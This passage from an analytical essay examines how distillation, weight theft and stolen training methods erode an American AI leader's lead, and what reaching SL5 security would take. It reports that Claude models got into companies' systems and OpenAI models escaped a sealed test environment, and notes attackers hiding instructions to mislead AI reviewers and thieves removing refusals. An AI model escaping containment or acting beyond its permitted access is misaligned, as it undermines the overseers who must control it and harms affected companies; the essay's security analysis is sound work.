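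Heavy use of a model is weak evidence that a company depends on it, though. On the grey market, Chinese users pay 70 to 90 per cent less than the official price for Claude, according to Uren. At that price, a company might use Claude heavily even if it could manage almost as well without it. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns* (2026), which argues for sanctions, concedes that outsiders can't easily measure how much a campaign improves a model.

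Beren (2026), in *Distillation Ain't What It Used To Be*, argues that distilled data mostly gives a model a starting point and that the big improvements come from reinforcement learning. A lab can get that starting point in other ways. DeepSeek trained an early version of R1 with reinforcement learning alone, which worked but was less efficient. Chinese labs could also pay Chinese experts to write out solutions, as American labs pay experts through data companies. Beren says his own company, Zyphra, distils other models because that is much cheaper than organising people.

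Lambert came to a similar view in February. He estimated that MiniMax and Moonshot had collected 150 to 400 billion tokens between them, enough to "meaningfully improve" the later stages of training, but he didn't think distillation was crucial. He called DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges negligible. He made these judgments before the campaigns in the September report, whose totals were more than ten times as large. But he later argued that each exchange contributes less to a finished model now that labs do more reinforcement learning. If he is right, the number of exchanges matters less.

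The sceptics better explain how distillation fits into training, and the evidence doesn't support the claim that Chinese companies would fall far behind without it. But even the sceptics accept that distillation saves money and speeds up work in new fields. It seems reasonable to estimate that it shortens an American leader's lead by one to six months. Six months is almost as long as the average American lead over China.

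### Why having fewer customers would hardly help

A rival needs only a tiny share of a popular model's output to distill it, so distillation doesn't fit the simple model, in which each additional unit of deployment adds the same amount to the hazard. Alibaba's campaign peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day, from about 3,500 accounts. At that rate, sending a million prompts would take about eight hours. A leader with a tenth as many customers could still have 3,500 fraudulent accounts among them.

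Most of the damage therefore comes from opening the model to the public, and growth after that adds little. A larger service does make distillers harder to spot among ordinary customers, and it gives resellers more conversations to record and sell. Still, a company that has decided to sell its model to the public has little reason to stay small for fear of distillation.

It can try to keep distillers out instead. Anthropic looks for groups of accounts that behave alike, blocks requests that seem designed to extract training data, and asks some users to prove who they are. It also shows customers only a summary of Claude's reasoning. But when Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts that Alibaba was using, Alibaba quickly switched to another pool. Uren reports that some resellers travel to poor countries to recruit people who will pass identity checks in person. He doubts the US government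 can do much about a market this profitable, and Lambert thinks stopping distillation completely is almost impossible.

The defences can make a particular model less attractive to copy. Zhipu tried to copy Fable's hacking skills but gave up when Anthropic's safeguards spoiled its results. It then turned to the older Opus 4.6 and another US company's best model, which it judged less well protected. Anthropic kept some of Fable's abilities to itself, but its US rivals would have had to do the same to stop Zhipu from getting similar ones elsewhere.

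Stronger defences also have drawbacks for the company. The NSA, CISA and FBI recommend subtly altering the answers given to suspected distillers, which makes the answers less useful for training. Any honest customer wrongly suspected of distillation would get the altered answers too, and might not know it.

### Limiting who can use the model

A leader can avoid most distillation by offering its best model only to customers it has chosen. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to about 150 organisations under Project Glasswing to help them find security flaws in their own systems, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic launches powerful Fable 5 model publicly*. By September Anthropic had seen no attempts to distil Mythos Preview or its successor, Mythos 5. Distillers may have avoided detection, but a campaign of millions of exchanges would stand out among 150 known customers.

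Mythos 5 shows how a company can restrict a model's answers without restricting where its weights are. Anthropic released it on 9 June together with Fable 5, a public model with the same weights. Fable 5 passes certain requests about hacking, biology, chemistry and distillation to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8, as Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports. At launch, Anthropic said that these safeguards were triggered in less than 5 per cent of sessions. In the other sessions, customers, including any distillers, get answers from the same weights that Mythos 5 uses.

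Any data centre that serves Fable 5 to the public also holds the weights of Mythos 5, so keeping the list of Mythos 5 users short does not reduce the number of copies. Mythos Preview had no such public counterpart when it came out. Anthropic could serve 150 organisations from fewer places than the whole public, which should have lowered the part of the hazard that depends on deployment. The weights could still have been stolen through Anthropic's own staff or its hosting partners' machines.

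A limited release also relies on everyone with access to keep others out. Fortune (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that the contractors who reached Mythos Preview in April did so on the day Anthropic announced it. They belonged to a private online group that looks for unreleased models, and one member worked for a company under contract to Anthropic. The group guessed the model's location from details of Anthropic's past practices that hackers had taken from Mercor, a training-data supplier. The Next Web reports that members gave Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration as proof.

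Anthropic said it had no sign that the access went beyond the contractor's systems or affected its own, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). The group reportedly didn't use the model for hacking, but a state with the same key could have done so for the two weeks it took Anthropic to notice.

At an ordinary account's pace, two weeks with one key would not have been enough for a large distillation campaign. Each account averaged about 860 exchanges a day at the peak of Alibaba's campaign. At that rate, one key would yield about 12,000 exchanges in two weeks, or about 1 per cent of the million that Lambert considers typical. A key with higher limits would yield more, but heavy use would also be easier to notice. A thief with little time would probably gain more from using the model than from trying to copy it.

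With 150 organisations, incidents like this are hard to avoid. If each has a 1 per cent chance of letting in an outsider in a given year, there is a 78 per cent chance that at least one will. The leader can recover from such a lapse by cancelling the key, but it can't take back a copy of the weights.

If a company keeps a model entirely internal, as Anthropic does with Model 2, outsiders can't collect its answers. Some of its abilities may still reach rivals through the company's public models. Lambert notes that frontier companies use internal models to generate training data for the models they sell, and Anthropic's staff use Model 2 to generate data. If Anthropic trains a public model on that data, rivals who distill the public model can copy part of what it learned from Model 2.

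Holding a model back also doesn't stop rivals from improving by other means. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts that a delayed or restricted release would temporarily set back some Chinese companies, with independent ones hurt most and large technology companies with their own data hurt less. Epoch AI thinks that withholding the best models would make it hard for companies with less computing power to keep up through distillation. Both could be right if the rivals that depend most on distillation fall behind while the others keep improving.

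Holding a model back also delays rivals only until somebody sells one as good. Suppose a rival needs three months to collect answers and train on them. If the leader holds its model back for six months, the rival finishes nine months after the model was ready instead of three. But if another company releases an equally capable model after two months, the rival can finish by month five, and the leader has given up six months of public sales for a two-month delay.

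## How AI-assisted security work can lengthen the time to theft

A leader that holds a model back can use the time to harden its systems. In the simple model, hardening did little good if it took longer than the thief needed to steal the weights. The benefit therefore depends heavily on how quickly a company can get from SL3, roughly where OpenAI and Anthropic are now, to a level that would hold off a state. The company's own AI can do part of the work, but it can hardly speed up construction, chip manufacturing or background checks, and attackers have AI as well.

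### What SL5 requires

Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) turned RAND's 2024 outline of SL5 into a draft standard, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*. They wrote it for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit that brings together security engineers from AI companies, data-centre operators and government specialists. OpenAI's security chief and Anthropic's deputy security chief contributed but don't necessarily endorse all of it. This first version covers only the measures that a company has to plan years ahead. It is meant to stop an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion.

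Under the draft, the weights stay in a "weight enclave", a group of isolated machines inside a single building. Only approved and cryptographically signed programs can run there, and engineers can't test code on the machines interactively. Hardware caps outgoing data, and anything too big for the cap has to be moved on encrypted storage devices. The enclaves sit inside a larger network for other research, which can link several sites but has no connection to the outside world. Thiergart and colleagues warn that these rules may make it infeasible to train one model across several sites.

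The draft also rules out wide deployment, because nothing on the network is open to the public. Thiergart and colleagues mainly have in mind a company close to automating AI research, whose best model is worth more for the research it does than as a product. A leader that wanted both SL5 and public sales would need to sell a separate, less sensitive model. Anthropic couldn't keep Mythos 5 at SL5 while selling Fable 5, for example, because the two have the same weights.

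The table lists the main requirements. Its last two columns are a rough judgement, because Thiergart and colleagues don't estimate how much AI could shorten the work.

| Area | What the draft requires | Work that AI could speed up | What has to wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight enclaves | Isolated machines, signed programs only, a hardware cap on outgoing data | Rewriting and testing software, cutting out programs that don't need the weights | Installing equipment, moving researchers to new tools |
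| AI chips | Chips that shut out the computer they are attached to, encrypt data between chips and resist tampering | Checking designs and the chips' built-in software | Chip makers' design and production schedules |
| Buildings | Windowless enclosures with radio shielding, double interlocking doors and alarms | Planning | Construction and inspection |
| Staff | Five levels of vetting, two people present wherever someone could reach the weights | Searching public records | Interviews, hiring, possibly new laws |
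| Suppliers and data | Inspection of parts, screening of all incoming data for hidden attacks | Much of the screening | Suppliers' cooperation, unsolved research problems |
| Monitoring | Continuous checks on staff, machines and outgoing data | Reading logs and flagging oddities | Human investigation, compliance with privacy laws |

The chips may take longest to secure. NVIDIA's Blackwell chips can already isolate the data they are working on, but they rely on the ordinary processor beside them to do it, and NVIDIA doesn't promise protection against physical attacks. Chip makers have to add better security features before a design goes to the factory, and developing those features takes years. Thiergart and colleagues suggest a workaround that doesn't need the chip maker's help. The AI company could restrict the chips to a small set of programs, after verifying that none of them can leak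 data, either alone or in combination. AI might make the verification much faster, since it is mostly software analysis.

The buildings have to meet rules written for rooms that hold US intelligence secrets. Shielded racks must weaken radio emissions by 100 decibels, a factor of ten billion, so that nobody outside can reconstruct what the machines are doing. Nobody may bring in a phone or any other wireless device.

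Vetting is hard for private companies because they can't see what government investigators can. Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether private vetting is good enough for SL5. In *Security*, a talk given the year before, Thiergart (2025) said that US security clearances take too long for the AI industry and that many critical engineers aren't US citizens. She also thought it would be extremely hard to get engineers to move to the desert to work beside the data centres.

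### How long it might take

The oldest estimate of how long it would take to reach SL5 is also the longest. In the talk *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, Ladish (2024) said that the research and development for SL5 might take as long as five years, a figure he took from RAND. He had worked on Anthropic's security team and hoped someone would prove the figure wrong. A year later, Dean forecast that moving from SL3 to SL5 would take about 12 months. The security professionals he polled tended to think that SL5 would take more than six months even with the government's full support. The SL5 Task Force wants companies to have done the slow preparation by 2028 or 2029, so that they can reach SL5 within six months of deciding to.

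These estimates are closer than they look. Five years from Ladish's talk in February 2024 is early 2029, within the Task Force's window. Dean's 12 months start only once a company has reached SL3 and the government has made that company's security a top priority. If both happened today, the company would reach SL5 at the end of 2027.

AI shortens only the part of a programme that it can help with. If it speeds up a share f of the work by a factor of s, a programme of T months takes

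T × (1 − f + f/s)

months. If AI does 60 per cent of a 12-month programme five times as fast, that part falls from 7.2 months to 1.4. The other 4.8 months don't change, so the whole programme takes 6.2 months. At the 10 per cent monthly hazard assumed earlier, the chance that theft comes first falls from 70 to 46 per cent.

Even infinitely fast AI would save only another 1.4 months. The company would gain more by using AI for more tasks. If it could raise the share of the work AI helps with from 60 to 80 per cent, the programme would take 4.3 months.

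The formula holds only if the tasks are done one after another. If builders need 12 months and programmers work alongside them, faster programming doesn't finish the project sooner. The formula also doesn't apply to Dean's estimate, because his 12-month figure is already based on AI that is better than any human at cybersecurity.

Starting the slow work early helps about as much as AI does in this example. A company that had finished its buildings and bought suitable chips in advance, as the Task Force wants, would have six months of work left instead of twelve. If AI then did 60 per cent of that work five times as fast, the work would take 3.1 months, and the chance of theft before it was finished would be 27 per cent. However, the preparation takes years, and the weights are exposed in the meantime unless the company also makes quicker improvements.

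### What AI has done for defenders

Most of the defensive work AI companies have reported so far concerns public software. In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 found more than 500 previously unknown, high-severity flaws in open-source libraries with little or no prompting, according to Axios' *Anthropic's new model is a pro at finding security flaws* (2026). Hill's *Claude found 10,000 critical bugs in a month* reports that Claude Mythos Preview, working under Project Glasswing, found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity in the code of some fifty organisations in about a month. The organisations now struggle to fix flaws as fast as the model finds them.

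AI can also help show that a program has no flaws of a certain kind. In formal verification, somebody writes a mathematical proof that a program has some property, such as never crashing, and a computer checks every step. This used to be far too expensive for most software. The proof for seL4, a small operating-system kernel, took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines to cover 8,700 lines of code, according to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025). Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argues that language models suit this work unusually well because if a model makes something up, the checker rejects the proof and the model tries again.

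In October 2026 Anthropic and the company Theorem announced that Claude had proved security properties for 123 open-source libraries. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude also found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. The proofs total 180 million lines (Smith, 2026, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*), 900 times as many as for seL4.

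The comparison with seL4 makes the new proofs look stronger than they are. The seL4 team proved that the kernel does what its specification says, while Claude proved that 239 test programs built from the libraries finish without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. A program can meet that second standard and still send a file to the wrong person. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) explains that the proofs cover inputs under 64 megabytes on a simplified model of a Linux computer with a RISC-V processor.

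Many more servers use x86 processors, which are harder to model. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presented a proof covering one complete x86 program running on Linux. Human experts produced the proof with the help of frontier models. So the method is spreading to the machines that companies use, but it is still far from covering everything on a server that holds weights.

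People still have to decide what to prove. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) point out in *The proof is in the spec* that a proof applies only to a particular description of the program and its surroundings. If the description leaves out a route a thief could use, the proof doesn't cover it.

### From public software to one company's weights

An AI company benefits from safer public software only to the extent that it uses that software. Its security also depends on its own code, network settings and staff. In the incidents that Anthropic disclosed in July 2026, Claude models got into real companies' systems because an outside testing environment had an open internet connection that it shouldn't have had. A proof about a software library would not have prevented that, and it would not stop an employee from taking a bribe.

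The number of flaws a company has fixed is also a poor measure of how safe its weights are. Suppose the software protecting them starts with 100 flaws, any one of which would let a thief in. The company has the same independent chance of fixing each flaw, and the thief has an even chance of finding each one that remains. If the company's chance of fixing each flaw is 90 per cent, the thief has a 99 per cent chance of finding at least one. If it is 99 per cent, his chance is 39 per cent.

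| Flaws at the start | Share the company removes | Thief's chance of finding at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90% | 99% |
| 100 | 99% | 39% |
| 10 | 90% | 40% |
| 10 | 99% | 5% |

In the table, each flaw has an independent chance of removal, so starting with a tenth as many flaws helps about as much as raising the share removed from 90 to 99 per cent. This is a good reason to allow as little software as possible inside a weight enclave. A small enclave is also easier to verify formally.

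When searching for flaws in its own systems, a leader has two advantages over an attacker. It has the source code, and it can use its best model before outsiders can. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company has used its models since Mythos Preview to look for weaknesses in the isolated environments where it trains and tests AI. Attackers who later get the same model will probably miss many of the flaws it missed for the company. The leader therefore gains most by searching before release, and a limited release gives it more time to search.

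### What AI does for attackers

Outsiders can also use a public model to attack an AI company. In July 2026, three researchers at Hacktron, a small security firm in India, used Claude to break into OpenAI, according to CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (2026). CBS News' *AI security experts say they used Claude to hack ChatGPT* (2026) reports that they needed less than 72 hours. Slashdot's *Gemini Breached Three Outside Systems, and Claude-Using Researchers Breached OpenAI* (2026) quotes the researchers as writing they combined two critical flaws to take over several employees' ChatGPT accounts.

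*AI cybersecurity risks explode as Claude used to break into ChatGPT* (Rao, 2026) reports that Hacktron's break-in was part of a bug-hunting programme. A ChatGPT account doesn't contain any weights, and friendly testers don't have to copy out terabytes undetected, as weight thieves would. But employees may discuss unpublished methods with ChatGPT, and those are short enough to steal through a chat account. It is also worrying that Hacktron had only three people working for three days, whereas RAND's class for criminal syndicates assumes about ten experienced people working for several months. *Researchers used Claude to hack OpenAI* (Bradbury, 2026) treats the case as a sign of how quickly AI is making sophisticated hacking easier.

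When AI finds a new flaw, whoever acts first benefits. A fix to public software reveals where the flaw was, so every user has to install the fix before attackers exploit the flaw. An AI company that finds a flaw in its own private code can repair it without telling anyone. AI bug-hunting should therefore favour the defender more in private code than in public software. Galois' *You Can't Patch Your Way Out of This* expresses the hope that AI-written proofs will end the race to install fixes, because software that provably lacks a flaw doesn't need a patch for it.

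A company's AI agents give attackers another way into its systems. In its August post, Anthropic wrote that its staff were using autonomous agents on a scale that its older access and monitoring systems weren't built for. It now has to guard against its own models escaping its systems as well as outsiders using AI to attack them. OpenAI had already disclosed that its models escaped from a sealed test environment through a previously unknown flaw.

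Agents that do security work are themselves targets. Thiergart and colleagues warn that an attacker could hide instructions in code or data to mislead the AI systems that review it, and that no current method reliably detects this when the attacker is sophisticated. If a company gives an agent broad permission to repair its servers, anyone who misleads the agent can use that permission.

The company can limit what its agents may change and have people approve important changes, but these checks slow the work. If they reduced the speed-up in the 12-month example from fivefold to twofold, the programme would take 8.4 months instead of 6.2.

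### What hardening costs

Anthropic's hardening work in 2026 gives some idea of how much other work a company has to put off. In early April its security team concluded that the company's exposure was growing faster than its defences. The company moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, took some researchers off model training, and paused most new product features. Each team had to meet strict conditions before returning to its old work, and most had done so by early summer.

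In return, fewer people and programs had permanent access to the systems that hold weights. The computing clusters now blocked all outgoing traffic by default, and staff could see more of what was happening on each machine. The company-wide effort made these improvements in several months rather than years, but the security reviews reported in December put Anthropic at or just below SL3. If they are right, much of the slow work for SL5 remains.

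Full protection would cost far more. Ladish guessed that SL5 would take about a third of an AI company's total budget, though he said the estimate wasn't well calibrated. He thought companies might reach SL3, and some of them SL4, because they want to protect valuable property and avoid doing harm. He didn't expect those motives to be enough for SL5, which is extremely difficult and would leave any company that paid for it behind its competitors.

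Slower research may matter more than the money spent on security. When a company restricts access to a model or to knowledge about it, fewer people can work on each problem. Thiergart thought that the strict separation typical of secret government programmes would make AI companies far too unproductive. A leader that tightens security clumsily could lose as much of its lead as it was trying to protect. A 10 per cent slowdown lasting a year sets a company back 1.2 months, and a 50 per cent slowdown sets it back six months, nearly the whole of the average American lead over China.

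Companies' public commitments in 2026 were modest compared with the SL5 draft. After the July incidents, Anthropic asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced hacking safeguards to commit to a set of practices. These include sealed test environments with no internet access by default, checks before every test, and monitoring that can stop a test in progress. Anthropic said it was following the same practices internally and would "redouble" its security efforts, but gave no date for reaching SL4 or SL5. Some other developers have made no public commitments on security, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026).

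### Whether anyone can keep a state out

Some people in the field think that an AI company can't stop a determined state, or could do so only by slowing its research so much that the effort wouldn't be worthwhile. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, argues against this view in *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, but he grants that an attacker can choose among many routes and has to succeed only once. Chinese hackers stole millions of applications for US security clearances, and the US and Israel sabotaged an Iranian nuclear plant that Iran had gone to great lengths to protect. Ladish adds that China got plans for the F-35 fighter by breaking into less secure contractors first.

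Brundage accepts that companies probably can't protect most of their algorithmic secrets, but he thinks they can protect weights, because the files are huge and almost nobody needs to handle them directly. Customers and most researchers only need to send the model questions or adjust it through an interface. A company could keep the weights in a highly secure system that lets only certain kinds of data through, in limited volumes. Several people would have to approve moving the weights, and well-funded testers would keep trying to break in.

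He points out that security sometimes succeeds. No terrorist has stolen and used a nuclear weapon, and the organisations that vouch for websites' identities routinely protect secret keys worth billions of dollars. Keys are the better comparison, because a thief can copy a key or a set of weights and leave the original in place, whereas a stolen warhead is missing from its store. Companies keep their most important keys inside special hardware that uses them without revealing them, and a weight enclave is meant to do the same for weights. But a key fits in a single small device, while a frontier model runs on many chips that constantly exchange data.

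The hardware for this wasn't ready in early 2025, when Brundage wrote that the available security features didn't scale to full-size models and that nobody had tested them enough against serious attackers. More than a year later, *AI Security Priorities* (2026) still listed protecting weights from the strongest attackers among the hardest problems in AI security. Brundage wants governments and philanthropists to help pay for better chips and for secure interfaces that every company can use. That would also reduce the competitive disadvantage that worries Ladish, since no single company would bear the whole cost.

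Brundage wants to make stealing a model much more expensive than recreating it. That gets harder as models improve, because a model that cost $5 billion to train is worth spending more to steal than one that cost $100 million. SL5 is meant to withstand operations costing up to $1 billion, but a state might find it worthwhile to spend more than that to steal a valuable enough model.

A leader can start hardening its security before this dispute is settled, because delaying theft can be worthwhile even if a state eventually gets in. If the hazard falls from 0.10 to 0.05 a month, the mean time to theft doubles from 10 months to 20. Brundage's case is strongest for the modest goal of delay, since limits on outgoing data and shorter access lists don't depend on new chips. There is much less evidence that a company could keep out a top-priority state operation for years, and none of the AI-assisted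 work reported so far has tested that.

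## How much of the lead a theft takes away

If a state steals the weights, the leader usually loses only part of its lead. It still has its newest work, its chips and the people who built the model, while the thief has a copy that is becoming outdated. This differs from the simple model, in which the leader gains nothing more from its AI after a theft.

### How far the gap shrinks

After a theft, the leader's remaining lead is roughly the age of the stolen version plus the time the thief needs to put it to use. Suppose a leader is 8 months ahead when a thief steals a version that the leader finished 2 months earlier. The thief takes a month to set the model up, while the leader keeps working. Once the copy is running, the leader is about 3 months ahead, so the theft has shortened its lead by 5 months.

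An old enough version of the leader's model is worthless to the thief. If the stolen version were 7 months old, the thief's own model would be just as good by the time he had the copy running.

An egress limit also reduces the damage from a theft it fails to stop, because the stolen version gets older while it is being copied. At the limit of 100 gigabytes a day from the earlier example, a thief needs 100 days to send out a 10-terabyte file. If the version was 2 months old when he began, the leader would be more than 6 months ahead when the copy started running.

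### One theft or many

The table continues the example with three kinds of thief. In it, the gap is the time since the leader was at the thief's current level.

| What the thief does | When the copy starts running | 3 months later | 6 months later | 12 months later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs the copy while his own research stays 8 months behind | 3 | 6 | 8 | 8 |
| Builds on the copy at half the leader's speed | 3 | 4.5 | 6 | 9 |
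| Steals a new 2-month-old version every month | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

A thief who only runs the stolen model loses his whole gain within five months. One who develops it further, for example with more reinforcement learning, keeps some of the gain. If he progresses at half the leader's speed, he still falls further behind, but by the end of the table he is 9 months behind instead of more than 14. If he could match the leader's speed, a single theft would keep the gap at 3 months permanently.

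Repeated theft has the same effect even if the thief can't improve the model at all. The gap grows from 3 months to almost 4 before each new copy arrives, then drops back to 3. The leader is doing the research for both sides, and working faster won't get it more than 4 months ahead while the thefts continue.

How often he gets in therefore matters a great deal. If thefts happen at random with a monthly hazard h, and the thief only runs his copies, the gap averages

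3 + (1 − e^(−5h))/h

months in the long run. At a hazard of 0.10 that is 6.9 months, so this leader loses only about a month of its average lead. At 0.50, or one theft every two months, the average falls to 4.8. The leader gains a lot by finding an intruder after his first theft and throwing him out.

A company that discovers a theft will probably tighten its security. Banerjee suggests in *Why Steal Model Weights?* that a thief might therefore have only one chance, though he wouldn't be surprised if there were many. A state that expects only one chance has a reason to wait for a more valuable model, so a period without thefts is little evidence of how safe the next one will be.

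### What a stolen model is worth

Banerjee lists reasons someone might steal weights and doubts several of them. He doesn't think a thief could make money by selling access to the model, because a country like Russia has too few chips to match OpenAI's prices. If the stolen model were unreleased, the company could also release it and undercut the thief. Another state might pay $100 million or more for the file, but Banerjee questions that price because anyone can download open models only a couple of months behind the best.

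If open models are four months behind the leader, as Epoch AI estimated for early 2026, anybody can already get to within four months of the leader for free. The theft in the example brings the thief to within three months, so his large espionage operation gains him one month.

The thief may still want the model for uses its owner would not allow. Banerjee's examples are mass surveillance and weapons development, after the thief has trained away the model's refusals. A small advantage in ability could matter a lot for some of these uses, and a thief doesn't need many copies to look for flaws in one government's network.

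The weights reveal the model's architecture but little about how the company trained it. Banerjee sees an exception if the company trained the model on its own internal documents, because a thief might then be able to extract the company's secrets from it. A commenter on his post doubted that this would work with current models. Banerjee also notes that anyone able to steal the weights has probably already taken many of the company's secrets, so a theft may be worse than the loss of the weights alone.

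He thinks the best reason to steal weights is to get an unreleased model, if it speeds up AI research. Free open models are a much poorer substitute for such a model. If the leader's internal model is four months ahead of its public one, and open models are four months behind the public one, stealing the internal model takes a rival from eight months behind to three. He has in mind targets like *Model 2*, which Anthropic's staff use heavily but customers can't use.

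### When the stolen model does research

Faster progress makes a stolen copy go out of date sooner. If the leader works twice as fast as before and the thief still works at the old pace, a copy that is three months behind leaves the thief six months of work to reach the leader's current position. A leader might conclude that it should hurry, since speed would protect its lead even after a theft.

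That conclusion depends on what made the leader faster. If the leader's pace doubled because of the model that was stolen, the thief's pace may double too. The thief would then need only three months to reach the leader's present level, and the leader's lead would stop growing. The leader would have lost five months of its lead and also the speed advantage that would have rebuilt it.

Models that speed up research this much seem to exist already. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, examined Anthropic's research in October 2026. Ajeya Cotra, a METR staff member who didn't work on the assessment, discusses its findings in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). Anthropic's models improved about twice as fast over the past year as in the year before, and AI is probably the main reason the faster pace has continued.

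Cotra infers that AI must have sped up the researchers by much more than a factor of two, because the training methods they improve are only one source of better models, alongside computing power. The researchers also need chips to test their ideas, and new ideas get harder to find as they use up the easy ones. She guesses, with a lot of uncertainty, that AI now makes them about ten times as productive. Anthropic's staff informally put it at about twelve times.

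A thief would not automatically get the same benefit. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (2026), Karthik Tadepalli argues that AI alone accounts for less than half of the faster progress once one allows for the extra chips that Anthropic probably gave its researchers. He uses a model from Ryan Greenblatt in which the speed of progress in methods is proportional to

labour^0.55 × computing power^0.45

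where labour includes the work of AI systems. If a stolen model made a rival's researchers ten times as productive and he had no more chips than before, his progress would be about 3.5 times as fast. If he could run only enough copies to make them three times as productive, it would be 1.8 times as fast. Either would be a large gain for a rival, but he would still trail a leader with more chips.

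### How far a shortage of chips holds a thief back

Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that the United States had acquired 72 per cent of the world's AI computing power since 2022, and 78 per cent in the first half of 2026, according to 何 (2026), *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*. China had about 18 per cent of the chips but only 10 per cent of the computing power, because many of its chips are weaker models. Epoch AI based its estimates mainly on customs records, which it could use because companies package almost all advanced AI chips in Taiwan.

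Those shares give the US about seven times as much as China, the ratio Dan Wang also gives in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) puts the ratio at nine and argues that this, rather than a few months' lead in research, is America's real advantage. A country with more chips can run more AI researchers and experiments at once and put more AI workers into its economy or armed forces, and it keeps that advantage if a thief copies its model weights.

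Greenblatt's formula roughly estimates how much a shortage of computing power slows a thief. If he has as much research labour as the leader but a ninth of the computing power, he improves his methods 37 per cent as fast as the leader. But AI labour also needs chips, and if he has only a ninth of the labour as well, his speed falls to 11 per cent of the leader's.

National totals may understate the thief's relative strength, because several American companies share the US total. A leading company with a fifth of that total would have about 14 per cent of the world's computing power. If China pooled its 10 per cent in a state project, the project would have about 70 per cent as much computing power as that company. By the same formula, it could improve its methods 85 per cent as fast if it had the same labour. Parrack considers this possibility among the objections to his argument. Pooling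 would be slow and disruptive, but a government that had just obtained the world's best research model would have a good reason to try it.

US policy could also change the ratio. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* describes Washington as choosing between a more transactional approach to China and stricter enforcement of its chip controls. If Washington allows more chip sales to China, an American leader loses some of its protection against the consequences of theft.

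The thief can also try to make the model cheaper to run. An opinion piece, The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, warns that Chinese developers could get around chip controls by distilling a stolen internal model into smaller ones. Distilling would be easier for them than for ordinary distillers, because they could see the model's raw reasoning and the probability of every token, and wouldn't rely on accounts that could be closed. The smaller models would probably still lose some of the original's breadth, as the models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 did.

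How soon a thief can use a stolen model also depends on his engineers. A frontier model needs software that spreads it over many chips, and the thief has to rebuild any of that software he didn't steal. China has many people who can do this, so a leading Chinese laboratory may need only weeks, while a country without such a laboratory could take much longer. Wang notes that American companies attract many Chinese researchers with high salaries and better access to computing power.

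### Why methods may matter more than one model

A thief who wants to keep up with the leader without stealing again needs the leader's training methods. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), RAND's companion to its work on weights, calls the ability to reuse stolen methods in each new model a "generative advantage". Its example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which made chatbots much more useful. A rival who had stolen this technique before its inventors published it could have improved every language model he trained afterward.

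Suppose the leader and the thief both need six months to turn new methods into a finished model. The thief steals notes that are two months old and takes a month to understand them. If he has enough chips, his next model comes out three months after the leader's equivalent. That is the same gap as after the theft of the weights, but it takes him more than half a year to reach it. His own research now starts from the newer methods, however, so he doesn't fall back to eight months behind.

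Several pieces of evidence suggest that methods account for much of recent progress. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) writes that better algorithms have been the main source of growth in models' abilities in recent years. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that the company trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 operations. He still calls computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research.

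If one chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, 30,000 chips can perform 10^26 in about three months. A large Chinese company could plausibly assemble that many chips. In *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a user of the forum LessWrong concluded that developers who trail the leaders may already have enough computing power to train dangerous models, if they learn the right methods. Vladimir Nesov replied that the statement covered only "most" Claude models, and that Mythos and Fable may well have needed more computing power. Besides the final training run, a company also needs computing power for the experiments it uses to find its methods, but a thief who steals the results can skip many of those experiments.

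Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) estimate in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* that better methods reduce the computing power needed to reach a given ability sixfold each year. This is their central estimate. They put 179 models on a single scale of ability using their scores on 38 tests. They then used three families of Meta's Llama models, each trained with one recipe, to estimate how much ability rises with computing power alone, and attributed the rest of the progress at the frontier to better methods.

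The estimate is very uncertain. The three families gave fourfold, fivefold and twentyfold savings, and the full range runs from no saving to fiftyfold. Ho and colleagues distrust the twentyfold figure but found no strong reason to drop it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues use an earlier estimate of about threefold a year, based on models released between 2012 and 2023.

If methods improve sixfold a year, methods that are eight months newer cut the computing power a rival needs by a factor of 3.3. If they improve threefold a year, the factor is 2.1. Either gain helps a thief considerably, but neither makes up for having only a ninth of the leader's chips. Closing that gap would take 15 months of progress in methods at the faster rate and two years at the slower one. Stolen methods are therefore most dangerous when the thief already has enough chips for a large training run.

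Some methods also work less well for a thief who can do only small training runs. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an invented example of a technique that saves only about 10 per cent of the computing power in a small run but quadruples the efficiency of a run 100,000 times larger. A thief limited to small runs might copy such a technique exactly and still see little benefit.

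AI companies behave as though their methods are valuable. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was withholding confidential details that might help other developers move faster. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said in December that the company believes it trains models more efficiently than its competitors do. If so, a rival has more to gain from Anthropic's methods than from those of other companies.

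### Why guarding the weights isn't enough

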